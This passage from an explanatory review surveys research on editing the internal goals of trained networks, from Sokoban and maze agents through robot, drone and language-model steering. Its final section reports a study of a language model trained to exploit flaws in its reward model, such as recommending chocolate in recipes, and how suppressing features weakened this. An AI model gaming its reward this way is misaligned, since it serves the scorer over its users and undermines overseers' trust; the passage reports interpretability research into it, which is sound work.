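Taufeeque and colleagues deliberately broke this process with one edit. In a level where the first route runs into a wall, they changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels. It stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, and in 48.9% of cases in channels for roughly the next ten moves. Unlike the edits that choose between two open routes, this one interferes with how the network handles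 obstacles, and the plan no longer matches the board.

Another experiment shows how a preference can exist without being stored anywhere. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward per step, so it should favour short routes, and it usually does. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two. It seems to take whichever route is finished first with enough strength, and usually picks short routes only because they take less time to grow.

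This is a problem for retargeting. The agent's preference for short routes comes from how fast activity spreads, so no activation encodes it. Someone who wanted to remove the preference would have to change the weights that spread the activity, and those weights also do the planning.

Changing those weights is possible within limits. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes fade before they are complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares, compared with 15×15 before, and a level with a dead end on a 40×40 board. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the dead-end level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic. (The paper's main text credits the factor of 1.4 with solving a 40×40 level, but its detailed account gives 1.2.)

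### Whether the Sokoban network has a target to change

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Wentworth's proposal assumes this kind of system. The evidence for planning is much stronger than in the maze network. They identified the plan, the weights that extend it and the process that discards bad routes, and found the same structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

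The planning is also fairly flexible. Bush and colleagues' network made sensible plans on boards with extra boxes and targets, and even on boards with no agent. The same weights can connect a box to a target wherever the two are on the board. But this is much narrower than a general-purpose search, because the network has only been shown to solve one kind of problem, and pushing boxes is built into the weights that extend its routes.

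Both teams edited routes and moves, not targets. The closest equivalent to moving the cheese would be to erase the real target from the eight channels that mark targets and write in a false one. Since routes grow backwards from targets, a new route should then grow from the false target to a box. If it did, the agent would push a box to a square the researchers chose, with its planning intact. It would still be unclear whether the agent had a new goal or was wrong about where the targets were. But unlike with the maze agent, researchers could watch the plan form and see whether other parts of the network were still guiding the agent towards the old target.

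Taufeeque and colleagues say their account of the network is incomplete. They can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason. Editing one box's target might therefore have unexpected effects on the others.

### Adding and removing connections in a written maze

Transformers can learn to solve mazes from a written description. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained models to write out the path through a maze from text that lists which squares are connected, then gives the start and the destination. The two models they studied in detail, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They differ mainly in how they keep track of word order. Stan learns a separate code for every position in the text, while Terry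 uses rotary embeddings, a method that depends on the distance between positions.

In both models, the first layer gathers information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer and looked for features that indicate particular connections. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan uses two, one specific to the connection and one that is much the same for all connections. This may be why earlier attempts to edit such models along a single direction failed.

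The edits change the model's map of the maze but not the destination. To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature to the highest value they had observed, at every semicolon in the text. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They tested each connection on 200 examples and counted an edit as accurate if the model then wrote the correct path for the altered maze.

Adding connections worked better than removing them, though only Terry's results are good evidence for this. With Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and every removal failed, but the removals failed for an unrelated reason. To test a removal, the researchers first had to give the model a maze with one more connection than usual, and Stan fails on descriptions longer than those it saw in training, so it was already failing before the edit.

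Stan fails if the text describes an extra connection, but it can sometimes use one that researchers insert into its activations. When this works, the edit puts the model in a state that it could not have reached from text, and it still plans a sensible path. So an unfamiliar combination of activations isn't always harmful, and here the edit avoided the part of the model that generalises badly.

The cheese vector had the opposite asymmetry. The top-right vector is a closer match, because opening a passage also had more effect than closing one. But in that case the corridor was already mostly closed, while Spies and colleagues removed connections that the text listed, so the two results may have different causes. In Terry, later layers may still get the connection from the two squares in the text, which the edit doesn't change.

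### When both routes lead to the same goal

A July 2026 comparison helps explain when steering vectors fail. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network without memory to reach a goal in a grid with an upper and a lower route. They chose which route they wanted only after training, then tried to steer the network towards it using successful runs along each route.

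Three of the methods rely on differences between the activations in the two kinds of run. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the average difference, like the steering vectors in the maze. COAST rescales activations to favour patterns found in the wanted runs, and K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the runs apart and pushes activations towards the wanted class. Poupart and colleagues compared these with further training and with their own method, policy gradient steering:

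| Method | Takes the upper route when steered up | Takes the lower route when steered down | Average path length when steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| CAA | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 | 4.34 |
| Further training | 0.86 | 0.92 | 4.59 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4.54 |

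The three difference-based methods did little or nothing, and CAA moved the network slightly the wrong way whichever direction it was meant to steer. The goal stayed the same throughout, but the two successful methods changed the route to it while barely lengthening the path.

The edit fails because the network receives the same image at the fork whichever route it is about to take. Its activations h are therefore the same in both kinds of run, and their difference is h − h = 0. The runs differ only after the choice, so a vector made from those later steps represents being on the upper route and doesn't help move the agent onto it.

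Policy gradient steering instead asks which change in the activations would have made the rewarded actions more probable. It computes

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a|o),

where G is the reward that follows action a, b is a baseline for comparison, and the last factor is the change in the activations that most increases the log probability of a when the network sees o. The method then adds a multiple of v to the activations on later runs.

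For example, suppose a single activation h decides the turn, and the network goes up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h)). If h is −0.141, that probability is 0.43. Going up earns +1 and going down earns −1. Both the runs that went up and the runs that went down are evidence for raising h, because a higher h makes the rewarded action more likely and the penalised one less likely. Raising h by 0.9 brings the probability of going up to 0.82. A difference-based method would produce an edit of zero, because h is −0.141 in both groups.

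So the result counts against only some uses of steering vectors. When the thing researchers want to control is visible in the input, they can make a pair of images that differ in it, as they did for the cheese vector. They can't do this for a preference between two ways of acting in the same situation, which is the more common problem in changing an agent's goals. The method that solves this problem needs a reward for the desired behaviour, so it brings back some of the difficulty of specifying a goal that direct editing was supposed to avoid.

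Poupart and colleagues also tested whether their vectors combine. They made three for a chess network, each from 40 puzzles about one tactic (forks, pins or skewers). With all three active, the network improved on every tactic by more than it did with that tactic's vector alone. The vectors didn't interfere with each other, but they may overlap, since each favors the puzzle's correct move and may partly make the network better at puzzles in general.

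## Changing goals inside robot policies and language models

The maze, Heist and Sokoban networks each learned a single task and could not be given another. Newer robot policies and language models get their tasks in words and have been trained to carry out many of them. This makes it easier to swap one task for another inside the network without breaking the rest. But Wentworth proposes changing a goal that the system acquired in training, which may be much harder than changing one it was given as an instruction.

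### Replacing the goal word in a robot policy

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its first part is an 18-layer vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction as a sequence of tokens (pieces of text and small patches of image). Its second part, the action expert, takes in information from the layers of the first and produces the movements.

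*Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) describes redirecting a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, without changing the text of the instruction. In one scene, the instruction tells the robot to pick up the black bowl on the stove and put it on a plate, but another black bowl sits on a wooden cabinet. The edit makes the activations at the word "stove" resemble those for "wooden cabinet". It counts as a success only if the robot puts the bowl from the cabinet on the plate.

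Policies trained on LIBERO often ignore their instructions. This policy succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes of the bowl tasks with no instruction. Perales Valdes and Garg therefore used only scenes where it succeeded at most 3 times out of 10 without an instruction.

They tried three edits. In the first, resampling, they ran the network on the same images with the other instruction and copied over the goal word's activations. This redirected the robot in 10 out of 10 attempts at layers 0 and 5, in both bowl scenes. In the second, they added a fixed steering vector, the average difference between the two words' activations. It worked 5 to 9 times out of 10 at its natural size and 8 to 10 times at double that size, while random vectors of the same length never worked.

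The third edit uses a sparse autoencoder. It sets the features most specific to the old word to zero and those for the new word to their usual values. With 16 features per word, it succeeded this often in 20 attempts:

| Change of goal | Layer 0 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl on the stove → bowl on the cabinet | 20 | 15 |
| Bowl on the cabinet → bowl on the stove | 8 | 4 |
| One grocery item → another (four scenes) | 16 to 20 | at most 3 |

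The results depend heavily on the choice of features. At layer 0, using more features lowered the first score from 20 to 8 and raised the second from 8 to 20. In one grocery scene, random features also worked 5 to 14 times out of 20. Zeroing the old word's features without adding the new ones almost never redirected the robot, so the edit has to supply a new goal, not just remove the old one. When an edit failed, the robot usually completed its original task, much as the mouse usually went to its normal corner.

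Layer 0 is only one block past the input, so an edit there is close to typing a different word in the input. Deeper edits better test whether someone can change a goal once the network has started to use it.

### Why edits to the goal word stop working in deeper layers

Resampling the goal word works up to layer 6 when the goal is a location, but only up to layer 2 when it is a kind of object. To test whether later layers restore the old word, Perales Valdes and Garg repeated the edit at every layer from the chosen one to the last, but it stopped working at about the same depth. Editing the whole instruction also made little difference.

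When they also replaced the activations of the camera tokens, the edit worked up to layer 13 for both kinds of goal. So by the middle layers, the camera tokens already encode the goal too, perhaps by marking the bowl to pick up. Changing only the word in those layers leaves these other copies in place.

Even the broadest edit fails in the late layers, probably because the action expert has already received the old goal. An edit at layer 13 can affect the action expert only through the last four layers, and everything the expert receives from earlier layers still reflects the original instruction.

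The maze network had no such side route, but in π0.5 a researcher has to edit early or change many tokens at once.

### Writing a clearer instruction into the weights

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) edited a policy's weights instead of its activations to correct a robot that misread its instruction. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", a version of π0.5 usually picked up the cube and dropped it before reaching the bowl.

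They replayed 21 of these premature releases with the same images and different wordings. Renaming the cube changed nothing, but when "in the bowl" came right after the mention of the cube, only one to three of the releases still happened. The policy seemed to connect "in the bowl" with the banana alone. It did much better with "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", so it had the necessary skill.

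Several attempts to reproduce the effect of the clearer wording failed. Abbas and Seraj found a direction in the image tokens that distinguished the cube from the banana and changed with the wording, but pushing along it prevented none of the 21 releases. Copying the average change at the tokens for the robot's own state didn't help either. Copying the changes at 40 separate positions, for the robot's state and the fixed parts of the prompt, left 8 to 15 releases, depending on the strength of the edit. Adding 32 image positions left none.

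The edit they kept calculates a change to the weights directly, without training. Suppose a layer receives the inputs (3, 4) when the robot misreads the instruction, and we want its output to be 10 higher. The smallest change that does this is to add (1.2, 1.6) to its weights, because 3×1.2 + 4×1.6 = 10. On the inputs (4, −3), the same change adds 4×1.2 − 3×1.6 = 0, so the output stays the same. For many inputs and outputs at once, the formula is

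ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V.

Each row of K is an input recorded under the original wording, and the matching row of V is the change the clearer wording would have made. The small number λ keeps the weights from changing too much. Abbas and Seraj applied the formula to 17 of the vision-language model's 18 layers.

In 128 new starting situations, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106. It fixed 81 failures and broke 2 runs that had succeeded. On the first 64 of these, they also compared it with simply rewording the instruction:

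| Policy | Successes out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 13 |
| Random change to the weights, same size | 9 |
| Edited | 50 |
| Unedited, with the clearer wording | 57 |

Rewording the instruction did slightly better than the edit, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.12). Rewording is also far simpler, so the edit is useful mainly when nobody can change the instruction. Building the edit also requires first finding a wording that works.

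The same method worked much less well outside the vision-language model. In another 64 situations, where the unedited policy succeeded 5 times, the edit to the vision-language model succeeded 55 times and an edit to the action expert succeeded 20 times. The simplest edit to the output layer never succeeded, and it closed the gripper at the start of 94% of episodes. At that depth the network has already turned the instruction into gripper commands, so an edit meant to make the robot hold on to the cube also affects its approach to the banana.

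Both studies of π0.5 suggest that the image tokens carry much of the instruction by the middle of the network. Changing only the image positions in layers 8 to 16 removed 19 of the 21 releases, while changing only the prompt and state positions removed 8.

The edit also had unexpected effects. It doubled the robot's success at picking up a pair of glasses, from 22 to 44 out of 64, and helped it put a cube to the left of a bowl but not to the right. Abbas and Seraj found no significant harm on the other tasks, but rerunning an unchanged policy alters about a third of the outcomes, so their tests could easily have missed small losses.

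They recommend editing when some input already makes the network do the right thing, and training when none does. For example, the robot never managed to pick up a flat box that was wider than its gripper, and none of ten different edits helped.

### Steering drones without disturbing their flight

An edit that disrupts a drone's control of its own motion can make it crash, a more serious failure than the lost cube that may result when a weight edit disrupts the robot's gripper. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) edited a policy's activations to make eight simulated quadrotors avoid collisions in a room full of obstacles. The layer they edited has just 30 activations, some describing the drone's own motion and others describing its neighbours and the obstacles.

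A small classifier detects activations that tend to precede a drone crash. Another small network then predicts what those activations would be ten time steps later on the way to a collision. The edit replaces the current activations with these predictions, so the policy reacts as if the danger were closer, and the drones turn away earlier but keep the same destinations.

In 2,600 layouts where the unedited drones had crashed, the edit reduced collisions from 5,623 to 583. Almost any disturbance would have prevented some of these crashes, because the layouts were chosen because the drones had crashed in them and the simulator repeated each run exactly. But the improvement persisted when the researchers put random noise back into the simulator.

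This result came from editing only the activations for neighbours and obstacles. When Das and colleagues also replaced those for the drone's own motion, there were 67,951 collisions, about twelve times as many as with no edit, plausibly because the drone corrected for movements it wasn't making. Editing a later layer, where the two kinds of information are mixed, was even worse.

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, replaced the fixed rule with a second network that chooses a new edit at every step. A sparse autoencoder first breaks the 30 activations into features, and the researchers select the ones that correlate with the behaviour they want to change. For each selected feature ℓ, the steering network chooses a multiplier m and an offset c:

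ℓ′ = mℓ + c.

If a feature is 0.2, m is 3 and c is 0.05, the edited value is 3 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65. The steering network receives the selected features, its own previous edit and task information, such as the other drones' positions. If an edit pushes a drone too far, the next edit can correct it.

The researchers trained a separate steering network for each of three behaviours. They tested each behaviour in 1,000 layouts and also tried a version that could only add offsets:

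| Behaviour | Measure (lower is better) | Unedited | Offsets only | Full edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a set velocity | Error in m/s | 0.322 | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| | Runs without a collision | 99.0% | 80.6% | 98.7% |
| Flying in a square | Error in the drones' spacing | 0.280 | 0.096 | 0.086 |
| | Runs without a collision | 99.5% | 76.4% | 98.5% |
| Avoiding cameras | Sightings per run | 3,597 | 1,261 | 1,151 |
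| | Runs without a collision | 99.1% | 45.8% | 96.5% |

Multipliers alone had little effect, perhaps because multiplying a feature that is zero leaves it at zero. A fixed steering vector made formation flying worse, and collisions occurred in more than three quarters of the runs. When the steering network edited all 30 activations directly, only 12.7% of the drones reached their destinations safely, compared with 99.4% for the full method. As in the earlier study, an edit works best when it leaves most of the flight controller unchanged.

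Avoiding cameras was a new objective for these drones, since their original training included no cameras. The objective is in the steering network rather than the original policy. The steering network learned it from a reward and receives the information about the cameras, while the original policy still flies to its destination, with altered activations. This is more like adding a second controller than retargeting a search, and the designers still have to specify a reward and train something on it.

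### Replacing a planned rhyme

A language model can also form a target that the instruction doesn't mention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

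Although the model writes one token at a time, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

They then took features for "rabbit" and "green" from other poems and added them at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the corresponding word. It also changed the words leading up to that ending. After a first line about moonlight, the original second line ended in "night", but the edited one was "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the couplet about the carrot, adding "green" had an effect only at the line break token.

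This is one of the clearest cases of changing an internal target and getting a sensible plan for reaching the new one. However, "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". In Wentworth's terms, the edit replaced a subgoal (the word the model was writing towards) at the expense of the outer goal (making the lines rhyme).

The evidence from other models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used simpler steering methods on a range of open models and could change both the rhyme and the words before it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the rest of the line didn't clearly lead up to the new word. When the researchers stopped steering just before the last word, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

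Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in three model families, and did so better in larger models. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The others kept using the rhyming word in the previous line, so editing them at the line break had almost no effect. The small models in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) showed no sign of a planned rhyme at the line break. They may choose the rhyme only when they reach it, though the methods could have missed a plan spread over many features.

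### Editing the goals of language-model agents

Agents built from language models have been harder to redirect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid world. They could read the positions of the agent and its goal from the activations, but simple resampling didn't reliably change what the agent did.

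In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added a steering vector for a chosen action to the last dozen or so tokens of an agent's reasoning. The agent took that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector. Changing the text of the reasoning had strong effects. A probe on the same activations could predict how decisive the agent would be, but decisiveness doesn't indicate which action it will choose.

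One possible explanation for both failures is that the agent's text also contains the goal and the plan. Even after an edit to a few activations, the model can still attend to the original text when it processes later tokens.

Repeating the edit in later layers can help. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), copying the activations for a different task through all later layers made two language models give that task's answer on every prompt, while copying them at a single layer did almost nothing. In π0.5, however, repeating the edit at the goal word didn't extend its effect because other tokens already carried the goal.

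Another approach is to edit how the model looks up its next subgoal. The method in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) first locates "goal heads", attention heads whose output transfers the subgoal when copied from one run to another. An attention head compares a query with keys at earlier tokens and retrieves the values stored at the tokens that match. For retargeting, replacing the query seems closer to changing a goal, because it changes what the head looks for. Replacing the keys and values changes what the head retrieves, which seems closer to changing a belief. But the subgoals still come from the context given to the model.

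### Instructed goals and trained-in goals

A network trained on many instructions must have activations that differ between instructions, or it would do the same thing every time. The rest of the network also learns to use those activations for different tasks. Replacing "stove" with "wooden cabinet" relies on both. The edit changes which instruction the robot follows and leaves its general tendency to follow instructions in place.

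A goal acquired in training, like the Sokoban agent's preference for short routes, may have no activations of its own. Researchers would then have nothing to replace, and, as Shah argued, the system's skills might suit only the old goal. A steering vector made from two inputs wouldn't help, because the goal is the same on both. Researchers could compare two networks trained on different goals, but the same activation might mean something different in each.

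Among these studies, another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues comes closest to editing a goal learned in training. It used a language model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the network that scores a model's answers during training. Those researchers first trained the model on documents describing the flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model began to exploit others too, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

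Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents these flaws. It was active in all 100 short chats they tested, whatever the topic, and users didn't have to mention the goal to activate it. Without the chat format, it was active in only 1 of the same 100 texts.

Suppressing this feature and several related ones weakened the behaviour. One of the supposed flaws was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. In one example, the probability that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the model had urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of its answers and to vote in another 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

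This is better evidence about trained-in goals than a change of instruction, but the researchers only weakened the goal and didn't replace it. The model was also a favourable case, because its training documents described the goal explicitly, which gave it a concept that researchers could look for.

Even here, part of the behaviour had become automatic. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because features for ordinary cooking now promoted that word directly. Suppressing the features for the flaws still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the direct connection remained. Anyone replacing the goal would have to find such connections too, or the model might keep recommending chocolate while pursuing its new goal.
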